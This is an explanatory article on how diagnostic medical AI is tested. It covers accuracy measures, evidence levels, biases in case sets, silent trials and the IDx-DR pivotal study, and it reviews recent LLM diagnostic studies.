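# Testing medical AI before use: diagnostic accuracy, clinical trials, and the line between diagnosis and treatment

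## What diagnostic AI does and the stages at which it can be tested

Diagnostic AI is software that works out what condition a patient has or may have, or that finds signs of a condition in an image or a health record. Treatment tools, by contrast, recommend, adjust or order a treatment. Developers and hospitals test diagnostic tools in stages, usually starting with old cases with known answers, then moving to current patients, and sometimes running a trial that compares patients whose doctors had the tool with patients whose doctors did not. Many tools go on sale before anyone has run such a trial, and people disagree about whether tools should be sold without one.

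In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step and requests further findings and tests before it settles on a diagnosis. On complex cases, it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The cases came from back issues of a medical journal, so no patient's care depended on the answers. The result makes it pressing to decide whether a hospital may use a tool on patients because it identifies the right disease more often than doctors do on test cases.

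### Kinds of tool

Image readers analyze a picture and report whether it shows signs of disease. Eye screening is a well-studied example. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition known as diabetic retinopathy, and the program LumineticsCore (IDx-DR in Europe) checks retinal photographs for it.

Risk predictors run on health records, usually automatically. InSight, for instance, uses a patient's electronic record to compute a risk score for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, and sets off an alarm when the score is high. Calling this "diagnostic" is slightly loose, because the illness may only be starting. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) sorted 8,532 AI studies from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov and gave software that forecasts a patient's course its own category, which held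 4,324 studies, compared with 3,828 for diagnosis. The counts are rough because a language model did most of the sorting and one study could fall into both categories.

The newest kind uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can converse and reason about a case in words. Given a patient's history, it returns a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. One such system, MAI-DxO, gives a single underlying model five roles. The first ranks the three most likely diseases and updates the ranking as findings arrive. The second picks up to three tests per round, and the third looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. The other two monitor the cost and check the work.

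The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) described one of the study's cases in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5, working without the five roles, requested a series of tests for nerve disease and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, requested a vitamin C level, and confirmed scurvy.

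The same software can do different jobs depending on who receives its output. Most often a clinician receives it and is free to ignore it, an arrangement usually called clinical decision support. A tool can also advise patients directly, and Microsoft plans to work with an American medical centre to let real patients interact with MAI-DxO. Other tools act alone. LumineticsCore produces its result without an eye specialist reading the photograph, and the clinic uses that result to decide whether to refer the patient.

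A tool's autonomy is how far its output takes effect without a clinician deciding. Rokach used four levels. At the lowest, the software runs silently and influences nothing. At the second, it advises a clinician. At the third, it is built into the hospital's routine, where it raises alerts or reorders a queue of patients. At the highest, it changes a treatment without a person reviewing each decision. Rokach found only 184 studies at this level, most of them on automatic control of blood sugar, which is treatment rather than diagnosis.

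### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool identifies as having it. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool correctly identifies as not having it. In the invented example below, 1,000 people with diabetes have their retinas photographed, and 100 of them have retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist.

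| | Has serious retinopathy | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 85 | 180 | 265 |
| Tool clears the patient | 15 | 720 | 735 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 85 out of 100, or 85%. Specificity is 720 out of 900, or 80%. The chance that a flagged patient is ill is 85 out of 265, about a third, and it depends on how common the disease is as well as on sensitivity and specificity. If only 20 of the 1,000 people had serious retinopathy, the same tool would flag 17 of them along with 196 healthy people, so about one in twelve flagged patients would be ill.

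Most tools compute a score and convert it to a yes or no using a cut-off that somebody has to choose. A lower cut-off catches more of the sick but also sends more healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, recommend that evaluators set the acceptable balance before the test starts, since it varies with the disease and the country. They cite a 2021 American comparison of seven tools for reading retinal images, made by five companies, in which sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. Among the 100 people with serious retinopathy in the table, the least sensitive tool would miss about 49 and the most sensitive about 14.

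The columns of the table depend on knowing who is ill, and the best available way of establishing this is called the reference standard. For retinal photographs, it may be the judgement of trained human graders. For an exercise test of the heart, researchers have used coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's own arteries. For a published case, it is the diagnosis that the journal printed. A mistake in the reference standard makes the tool's score too low if the tool's answer was correct, and too high if the tool made the same mistake.

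LLMs give a ranked list of diseases instead of a yes or no, so their accuracy is measured slightly differently. Researchers usually report the share of cases in which the correct disease came first, or appeared anywhere on the list. When the cases are past, written or simulated, that share is the tool's offline accuracy.

### A ladder of evidence

*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sets out a sequence of six levels at which an imaging test can be evaluated, one of which is accuracy. Researchers have since applied the scheme to AI. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* (Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an imaginary program that looks for blocked arteries in the brain after a stroke. The right-hand column follows that paper's example except in the last entry, which describes what an economic study of such a program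 would examine.

| Level | What researchers measure | The stroke program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Whether the images or outputs are usable and consistent | It processes brain scans reliably |
| 2. Accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity | It finds the blocked arteries |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether the doctor's diagnosis changes | The radiologist reaches the diagnosis faster |
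| 4. Treatment | Whether the plan for the patient changes | Surgeons remove more clots |
| 5. Patient outcome | Survival, complications, quality of life | Patients suffer less lasting brain damage |
| 6. Value to society | Costs set against health gained | The health gained is worth the price |

Fryback and Thornbury argued that success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. A program has to find a blocked artery before the finding can help the patient. But if the program only confirms what the radiologist had already seen, nothing changes at the higher levels. Success at one level is therefore only a reason to run the next study, which isn't worth running if the program fails.

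AI does not always fit the scheme neatly. The stroke program in the third row speeds up the radiologist's conclusion without changing it. Counting that as an effect on "diagnostic thinking" is generous, though minutes matter in stroke. Boverhof and colleagues also add a seventh level, local efficacy, which is whether results from elsewhere hold in a given hospital, with its own scanners, staff and patients. Their method for that level includes prospective monitoring, in which the hospital keeps checking the tool after it comes into use.

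### Where today's studies sit

The cheapest study uses a case set, a collection of past, written or simulated cases with known answers. Researchers run the tool on the cases and count the correct answers, which gives evidence at level 2. The *Science* study of MAI-DxO is an example. A case set can also give limited evidence at level 3 if doctors work through the cases twice, with and without the tool, and researchers compare their diagnoses, though the doctors know that no patient is waiting for the result.

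In a silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on live patients and hides the output from everyone who treats them. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology laboratories, says the AI system must be "frozen", meaning that nobody alters it during the trial. Silent trials expose problems that a tidy set of cases hides. For example, data may be missing when the tool needs them, or the answer may come too late to be useful. Some hospitals call this shadow mode. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), a British hospital trust ran a chest X-ray reader this way, hiding what it marked from radiologists and other clinicians. However long it runs, a silent trial can only produce evidence at levels 1 and 2, because doctors who never see the output cannot act on it.

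A prospective accuracy study enrols patients first, then compares the tool's answer with the reference standard for each one. It too belongs at level 2. A silent trial can also be a prospective accuracy study, but many are not. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of performance. Far fewer reported checking the tool's output against patients' actual clinical condition at the trial site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness.

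A randomised trial assigns patients or clinicians by chance to care with or without the tool and compares the results. It gives the firmest evidence of the designs in use at levels 3 to 5, because chance assignment makes the two groups alike in everything except the tool. A trial's level depends on what the researchers measure. Several trials of image readers for colonoscopy counted adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Finding more adenomas is a change in diagnosis. Testing whether fewer people then die of bowel cancer belongs at level 5 and takes far more patients and years. Deaths from bowel cancer are a clinical outcome, meaning something that happens to the patient's health. A process measure records how care was given, for example whether the diagnosis in the notes was appropriate, and belongs at level 3 or 4.

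If there is no randomised trial, a cohort study can follow patients who had the tool and patients who did not. The analysis has to correct for other ways the two groups may differ. Level 6 needs a separate economic calculation, which usually takes its health data from trials or cohort studies.

Most published evidence is at the lower levels. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) examined 173 imaging products certified for sale in Europe by March 2023. It found no peer-reviewed papers for 34% of them, only level 1 or 2 evidence for another 35%, and at least one paper at level 3 or above for 31%. Of the 421 papers added to an earlier count from 2020, 57% measured accuracy and about 24% dealt with any of levels 3 to 6, much the same share as in the earlier count. The search ended in March 2023, so it missed some large breast-screening trials published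 soon afterwards.

Tools that do the same task can be at very different stages of testing. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) found that, among tools that read retinal images, LumineticsCore had been through a randomised trial, SELENA+ had got no further than a silent trial, and OphtAI had been studied only on past images. The review found no published evidence for DeepDee.

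### What the ladder leaves open

The stages of testing put evidence in order but don't determine which stage a diagnostic tool must pass before a hospital may use it. Someone still has to decide whether accuracy on past cases is enough, whether the tool must also prove accurate on live patients, or whether a trial must show that patients do better.

Researchers have also not settled whether diagnosis and treatment belong in one sequence of testing stages or two. In Fryback and Thornbury's scheme, treatment comes in at level 4, as the doctor's response to the test. A tool that recommends treatment starts at that level. Researchers have mostly kept the two apart and have studied diagnosis far more. Rokach counted 768 registered studies of treatment recommendation, a fifth of the number for diagnosis. Some researchers have drawn up separate stages for treatment tools. *Artificial Intelligence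 for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), on software that would choose drugs for an irregular heartbeat, lays out six stages, which run from tests on past data, through a silent trial and a randomised comparison with ordinary prescribing, to surveillance.

LLMs make it harder to separate diagnosis from management, which covers everything decided after or alongside the diagnosis, including treatment, referral and follow-up. MAI-DxO chooses tests as it goes, and choosing tests is already part of management. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), physicians graded one model on both differential diagnosis and management in the same set of experiments. A hospital that buys such a system for diagnosis will have software that can also recommend treatment, and it will need to know whether evidence for the system's diagnoses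 also supports its treatment recommendations.

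## Accuracy on collected cases and why it can mislead

In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued in *Science* for testing medical software on difficult written cases, and researchers have tested diagnostic tools that way ever since. The best-known recent reports of AI outperforming doctors used such tests. A high score is good evidence that a tool can work out a diagnosis from a set of findings. But the tool may be much less accurate in a clinic, and most of the reasons have to do with how researchers assembled the cases.

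### Building and scoring a case set

Published cases are the easiest to get. The *New England Journal of Medicine* prints case conferences in which a specialist reasons through a real patient's illness before the diagnosis is given at the end. Researchers give a model the case without the diagnosis and ask it for a list of possible diagnoses (a differential).

Hospital records supply far more cases. Many teams use MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a clinician chose 19 conditions that an AI agent could diagnose using the actions available in a simulation, such as reading the history or ordering blood tests. Automatic filters then selected 10,000 admissions. The agent requests one finding at a time, and the software looks it up in the record. Researchers can also hire actors to play patients from a script, as medical schools do in examinations.

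Scoring takes judgement, because a model rarely words a diagnosis exactly as the record does. One common scale, the Bond score, runs from zero, when nothing on the model's list is close, to five, when the list contains the exact diagnosis. Two doctors usually grade the answers, but some teams use another LLM as the judge. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather, 2026) includes the instructions for one such judge. If the patient had an inflamed gallbladder, for example, the judge should accept an answer of bile-duct stones with a possibly inflamed gallbladder. In the paper's published peer reviews, a reviewer objected that the judge and the tool ran on the same family of models, so the judge might favour familiar phrasing. The team then had a board-certified doctor recheck the judge's decisions, and found high agreement and no bias towards either side.

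### What recent systems have scored

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models on 143 published cases and on 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two internal medicine specialists read the same emergency records as the model and each listed up to five diagnoses per patient. People quote several accuracy figures from this study, which cover different patients and use different scoring rules.

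| Cases | What counted as right | o1 models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 published cases | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 52% | |
| The same 143 | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | 78.3% | |
| The same 143 | Very close or merely helpful answers count too | 97.9% | |
| 70 of the 143 | Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | 88.6% | GPT-4: 72.9% |
| 76 emergency patients, at triage | Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | 67.1% | Doctors: 55.3% and 50.0% |
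| The same 76, seen by the emergency doctor | As above | 72.4% | Doctors: 61.8% and 52.6% |
| The same 76, on admission | As above | 81.6% | Doctors: 78.9% and 69.7% |

The 52% and the 97.9% come from the same answers to the same cases. Among the emergency patients, o1 led one doctor by 9 patients at triage and the other by 13. By the time of hospital admission, its lead over the better doctor had fallen to two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave slightly lower percentages because it counted 79 patients.

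Kather's study tested MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system, on the cases of 574 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, each with one of eight diseases. A second AI program played the patient, answering from the history in the notes. MIRA asked questions, ordered tests and made a diagnosis, choosing from more than 85,000 possible actions, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026). MIRA's diagnosis was right in 88.9% of cases, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

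Doctors worked through 311 of those cases in the same simulation. MIRA scored 87.8% on them, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified doctors and 71.1% for a mixed group of residents and specialists. (Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the 78.1% to six physicians, but six was the size of the mixed group.) MIRA was right in 48 cases that the board-certified doctors got wrong, and wrong in 18 that they got right.

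A study of Google's AMIE, a conversational system, appeared in *Nature* the same week in June 2026. The preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), describes the design. Actors played each patient twice, once with AMIE and once with a primary care doctor, over several visits by text chat. The order was random, and the actors didn't know which was which. The *Nature* study used 100 scenarios and 21 doctors. Specialists judged AMIE's plan after the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases and the doctors' plan in 72%.

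That figure is a score for the management plan rather than the diagnosis. An earlier simulated study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), came closer to testing diagnosis. Specialists rated AMIE above primary care doctors on 28 of 32 measures. Ratings did not differ significantly on the other four, which included whether the plan avoided inappropriate treatment and whether the answers were free of invented facts. Google has also tried AMIE with real patients, and the results for its care plans were less favorable.

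Microsoft's MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports that it was evaluated on published case records and emergency encounters from MIMIC-IV. The diagnostic tests it chose also had a lower estimated cost, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

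Most of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced. MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, and AMIE on Gemini 1.5 Flash. According to The Decoder, AMIE's design added almost nothing when Google's researchers moved it to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and general models such as GPT-5 were already about level with AMIE on a test of drug knowledge. A study of 21 LLMs led by the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham found that all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but often failed to plan the tests or draw up a workable differential diagnosis. The epocrates summary *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) concludes that such models are not reliable enough for unsupervised decisions. Today's best models would probably score higher on all these case sets, but that would not fix the problems with the cases or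 the scoring.

### Which patients get into the set

Editors publish cases that are hard or instructive. The 143 cases in the o1 study include Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung and liver, a rare overgrowth of immune cells, and infection with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. A general doctor may never see either in a whole career. Doing worse than a model on such cases is weak evidence that the doctor would also do worse on common complaints such as coughs and stomach pains. The selection may also inflate the model's score. Nearly every answer in the set is unusual, so the test doesn't penalize a model for suggesting rare diseases too often.

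Test sets built from hospital records tend to have the opposite fault of including too many clear-cut patients, which researchers call spectrum bias. MIRA's developers kept only patients whose first emergency diagnosis and final discharge diagnosis both fitted the target disease. They did this for fairness, since neither a doctor nor a program can find a disease whose signs appear a week later. But the rule also removed patients whose first diagnosis turned out to be wrong, who would benefit most from a second opinion. The developers replied to their reviewers that the remaining patients were far from simple, since many had several illnesses and one was taking 34 drugs.

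Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of diseases. MIRA was right in 98.6% of the 148 appendicitis cases and 72.4% of the 29 pneumonia cases, or 94% overall. If there had been 29 appendicitis cases and 148 pneumonia cases, the same accuracy on each disease would have given 77% overall.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, attributed MIRA's lead over the doctors mostly to conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. These conditions do raise the accuracy figure, but the case-by-case comparison doesn't support this explanation of the lead. MIRA finished 30 cases ahead of the board-certified doctors. Twelve of those came from appendicitis and pancreatitis, and another twelve came from pneumonia and urinary infections, where both MIRA and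 the doctors did worst.

Verification bias is another distortion. It arises when researchers know the true diagnosis for only some patients, and those patients are not a random sample. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. It flags 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%. The hospital gives the definitive test to everyone the tool flagged, but to only one in ten of those it cleared. Among the patients tested, the researchers find 80 ill people the tool caught and 2 it missed, so they calculate a sensitivity of 98%, well above the true 80%. They also find 90 healthy people it flagged and 81 it cleared, so they calculate a specificity of 47%, far below the true 90%.

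Which cases end up in a set drawn from old records depends on what the treating doctors suspected. A patient who was misdiagnosed with indigestion, went home and never came back has no confirmed diagnosis, so the case is either left out or included with the wrong answer. MIRA's original cases were all patients the hospital had admitted. Its developers also dropped 26 of 600 cases because the evidence for the diagnosis was missing from the record, for example when a pneumonia patient's chest X-ray had been taken elsewhere. When reviewers objected, the team wrote 80 new cases of pneumonia and lung clots, including some patients who could safely go home. MIRA did not send home anyone who needed to be admitted. This is reassuring about its admission decisions, which the original set could not test, although the new patients were partly invented.

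### What the tool gets to read

Before a journal publishes a case, a clinician has decided which symptoms matter, put them in order and left out the rest. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that results on such cases may overstate how well a model would do with messier data. Simulated conversations have the same problem. A reviewer of the MIRA paper called its simulated patient a "perfect historian" because the patient's answers came from a summary that a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known.

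The developers responded by checking 933 conversations by hand. The simulated patient never gave away the diagnosis, though it mentioned earlier test results in 31 of them. In a smaller sample, fewer than half of the patient's remarks were relevant to the diagnosis. The reviewer accepted that the agent was robust but noted that only a study with real patients could remove the limitation.

The MIRA study gives a rough idea of how much diagnosis depends on gathering information. A doctor who read the history and test results of 90 patients agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time, while the board-certified doctors who had to ask the questions and order the tests themselves were right 78.1% of the time. The gap is not an exact measure because different doctors did different tasks, but a test that provides the complete file skips a step where people often make mistakes.

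Researchers also have to decide what a simulation should return when a tool orders a test that the real patient never had. MIRA's simulation returned "N/A", while MAI-DxO's had an LLM make up a plausible result. MIRA's developers argue that invented results become hard to check in patients who have several illnesses and take many drugs. But returning "N/A" also has a drawback, because a tool that orders a useful test nobody thought of at the time gets no result.

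Published cases are also likely to be in an LLM's training data, so the model may have been trained on the answers. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's accuracy on cases from before and after October 2023, when its training data ends. It was 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The percentages imply only 34 newer cases, so the true accuracy on unseen cases could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-50s to the mid-80s. Memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the score, but the check is too small to rule out a modest contribution.

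The same team also tested o1-preview on six older cases that had never been released, so that no AI system could learn them, and it earned a median of 97% of the points. Six cases is a small sample, but the result supports the same conclusion. It is still unclear whether GPT-4o had seen MIRA's test cases in training. Outside researchers can obtain MIMIC-IV, OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4o's training data, and MIRA's developers agreed to state that the two may overlap. If they do, 88.9% is closer to an upper limit on MIRA's accuracy with new cases than to an estimate of it.

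### What the score leaves out

Accuracy counts every miss equally, so overlooking a lung clot lowers a tool's score as much as overlooking a strained muscle. On 18 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues looked separately at "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones that do serious damage if nobody thinks of them. o1-preview far outscored GPT-4, the residents and the senior doctors on how well it set out its reasoning in these cases. But at triage it listed a median of 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses, which was not significantly better than any of the three.

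Accuracy scores also don't reflect how many tests were ordered to reach a diagnosis. MIRA requested about 51% of the blood tests in each patient's record, against roughly 28% to 35% for the doctors. Xing pointed out that the extra information could explain MIRA's higher accuracy. The developers answered that the additional orders were cheap blood tests and that MIRA did not order more scans than the doctors. This reply addresses concerns about cost and radiation better than it addresses Xing's point, since doctors who had ordered the same tests might have closed part of the accuracy gap.

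Scoring rules can also create an artificial difference. In the first version of the MIRA paper, the program recorded 94.6% of the drugs that patients were already taking, and the doctors recorded 5.1%. Many doctors had written "continue home medications", as they would at work, and received no credit for it. After the team gave the phrase full credit, the board-certified doctors still reached only 12.5%, because many had listed just some of the drugs. Kather attributes this to how emergency doctors divide their time and does not present it as proof that the program is clinically superior.

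### The same tool in a clinic where few people are ill

Even a tool with none of these problems would be used on a different mix of ill and healthy people in care. As with the retinal photographs, the chance that a positive result is right depends on how common the disease is. Developers often include equal numbers of ill and healthy patients in a case set, but patients in a clinic are rarely split so evenly. The table compares results for 1,000 patients in a case set and 1,000 in a clinic, using a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both.

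| | Case set, half of them ill | Clinic, 2% of them ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 20 |
| Ill patients flagged (true positives) | 450 | 18 |
| Healthy patients flagged (false positives) | 50 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90% | 16% |

In the clinic, 98 of the 116 positive results are wrong, although the tool is as good as before at telling ill patients from healthy ones. Negative results become more reliable, since 882 of the 884 patients the tool clears are healthy. Whether the tool is worth using depends on what follows a positive result. Diagnosing 18 patients early may justify 98 unnecessary repeat blood tests but not 98 unnecessary biopsies.

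This calculation cannot be done with data from ill people alone. All 574 of MIRA's patients had one of the eight diseases, so its accuracy does not measure how often it would diagnose appendicitis in someone with a passing stomach ache.

The same arithmetic applies when LLMs rank diagnoses, because a sensible ranking depends on how common each disease is among the patients being diagnosed. Brodeur and colleagues tested this skill on five primary care cases, asking o1-preview how likely a disease was before and after a test result. It did about as well as GPT-4, though modestly better overall. The estimates of the 553 clinicians who had answered the same questions varied far more widely, so doctors are hardly a safe standard for this skill either.

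### What case sets are good for

When a program is tested on past cases, its wrong diagnoses can't harm the patients, which is reason enough to start there. Collected cases can also include diseases so rare that a single hospital would wait years for enough patients to test a tool on.

Collected cases also let researchers repeat a test exactly, which they couldn't do with patients in a clinic. GPT-4 had already worked through 70 of the published cases, so Brodeur and colleagues could compare it with o1-preview case by case. The two models did equally well on 48 cases, o1-preview did better on 17, and GPT-4 did better on 5. MIRA's developers chose a simulated patient over actors for the same reason, and could then change one thing at a time. The program's performance held steady when the patient spoke only French or insisted on being perfectly healthy.

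Case sets are most useful for ruling tools out. A program that cannot name the disease when a clinician has already laid out the relevant facts is unlikely to do so when the patient is confused and half the results are missing. But a tool built for common complaints might do badly on a journal's difficult cases and well in a family practice, so the cases should resemble the intended work. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, and it becomes weaker as scores approach the maximum. On the six unreleased cases, o1-preview scored 97% and GPT-4 scored 92%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that most tests of this kind are now too easy for LLMs, and they call for trials with patients.

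### What real emergency records repair

The o1 study's test on 76 emergency patients addresses several of these objections. The researchers drew the patients at random from a two-week period, so nobody picked them for being puzzling or typical. The model received text straight from the hospital's records, which are private, so o1 is very unlikely to have seen them in training. It also had to answer at triage, when little information was available, and its lead was widest there. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

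That is fair as far as the text goes. But the sample contained only patients whom the hospital admitted to a general medical ward or to intensive care. Most people who visit an emergency department go home, and a large part of the job is telling the few dangerous cases among them from the rest. The study provides no evidence on how well the model does this. A sample of 76 patients at one academic hospital also cannot show how the model would do with children, injuries or another hospital's style of note-taking.

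The reference standard was reasonable but not independent, because the two doctors who established each true diagnosis also graded the answers. They established the diagnoses by reading the whole record, including later visits. They did not know which answers came from the model, and when asked to guess, they mostly said they couldn't tell. Their initial grades matched only 54% of the time, so differences in their judgment could easily explain a difference of two patients on admission.

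The comparison doctors specialized in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. They worked from the patient's file and could not see or question the patient, which is normal for an LLM but unusual for a doctor. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept because emergency staff mainly decide which patients are most urgent, who needs a bed and what to do immediately, while an exact diagnosis can often wait.

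The text also included the clinicians' thinking. According to the methods in the preprint, the triage record contained the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. The later stages added the emergency doctor's written reasoning, and then the admitting team's assessment and plan. The model and the comparison doctors read all of it, so the comparison was even, but o1 reached 81.6% accuracy while working from the conclusions of people who had examined the patient. A tool at a live triage desk might have to answer before anyone had written those conclusions down.

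## Accuracy on real patients before the tool affects their care

To find out how well a tool works with incomplete records and an ordinary mix of patients, researchers have to run it on patients as they arrive. This carries little risk if nobody treating the patients acts on the output. Silent trials, in which the hospital hides the output from staff, mostly check whether a tool works in one place. Prospective accuracy studies measure its accuracy, often by comparing its output with a better test than ordinary care provides.

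### A silent trial step by step

Some infants have a kidney that swells because urine drains poorly. The swelling may go away by itself or need surgery, and finding out can take years of repeat scans, sometimes with a catheter and radiation. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool built at a Toronto children's hospital to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery.

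The tool had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen ill patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect tool has an AUC of 1, and coin-tossing gives 0.5. It doesn't depend on any cut-off, so it is useful for comparing tools.

From August to December 2020, the clinic treated infants as usual while a separate research team ran the tool on the scans from each visit and hid the predictions from the clinicians. The reference standard was whether the child eventually had surgery. Hiding the predictions protected both the patients and the measurement, since a surgeon who saw a high score might have operated because of it and made the prediction come true. The clinical experts had agreed on a target of 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful,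 and the researchers set the cut-off to match.

The AUC fell to 0.50. The tool flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero. The new patients were younger than the original ones, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side made almost no difference. The main cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

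By then the researchers had used the trial's data to fix the tool, so they could no longer test it fairly on the same data. They retrained it on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on later patients. The tool had an AUC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. At those rates, about four in five of the scans it flagged showed kidneys that did not need surgery, so a negative result would be more informative to a doctor than a positive one. More testing on the original images would not have exposed the format problem, because those images had all been processed the same way.

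### Calls to make silent trials compulsory

Other silent trials are often less thorough. Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 of them in their review, published in *Nature Health* as part of Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration on this kind of testing. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov complained that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others gave no details of how the tool performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines for running silent trials. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also call the evidence from this stage "conceptually unsettled".

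Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI and worked on the Toronto study, wants hospitals to be required to run silent trials before they adopt AI tools. She argues that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. The Toronto result supports her, because a test at another hospital could easily have missed a mismatch in the Toronto clinic's files. CANAIRI's founding commentary, *Artificial intelligence in context*, lists other questions a hospital can settle with a silent trial, such as which cut-off to use and whether the tool is less accurate for some groups of local patients.

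But a mandate would achieve little without a standard, because a hospital could comply by running the tool for a week and confirming that it didn't crash. Measuring accuracy takes much longer when the disease is uncommon. To estimate a sensitivity of around 85% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs about 50 patients with the disease. If 2% of its patients have it, the hospital has to run the tool on about 2,500 people and establish the true diagnosis of each. Small hospitals would probably have to pool their results, which partly defeats the purpose of a local test. CANAIRI is now drafting guidance.

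### The pivotal study of IDx-DR

Accuracy matters most when no clinician checks the tool's answer. LumineticsCore (then called IDx-DR), which reads retinal photographs, was the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to work on its own. The FDA relied partly on a prospective accuracy study conducted at ten American primary care practices in 2017 and reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

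The researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no known retinopathy and no symptoms such as persistent vision loss. Partway through, they began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, because they needed enough participants with retinopathy to measure sensitivity. Of the participants recruited this way, 32% had retinopathy that was more than mild, compared with 19% of the rest. The researchers had planned for this and adjusted the specificity figure accordingly.

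Each practice chose staff members who had never photographed an eye, and they received four hours of training. They took four pictures per patient. If the software rejected them, the staff tried again, and after three failed attempts they widened the patient's pupils with drops. A certified photographer then took a wider set of stereoscopic photographs and an OCT scan, which measures the thickness of the retina. Three expert readers at a specialist reading center in Wisconsin graded the photographs, and the majority decided the grade.

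The photographers, readers, practice staff and statisticians didn't know what the software had concluded. IDx, which made the software, paid for the study. To keep IDx from interfering, an outside firm locked the software and held the images and results until the data were final.

The researchers set targets and lower values in advance. They hoped to reach the targets, which are in the table, but the statistical test only required them to rule out the lower values.

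| | Value to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and missed 25. It flagged all 16 who had the most advanced form. The best estimate of its sensitivity is above 85%, but the study didn't prove that, because the true figure could plausibly be 82%. The abstract gives only the targets, so a reader could easily miss this uncertainty.

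These figures leave out patients whose eyes the software could not read. Of the 852 people with a complete expert grading, 33 had no usable pictures, and 10 of those 33 had the disease. If a clinic refers none of the 33 to a specialist, the 10 count as missed and sensitivity falls to 83%. If it refers all 33, sensitivity rises to 88%, but 23 people make a trip they didn't need.

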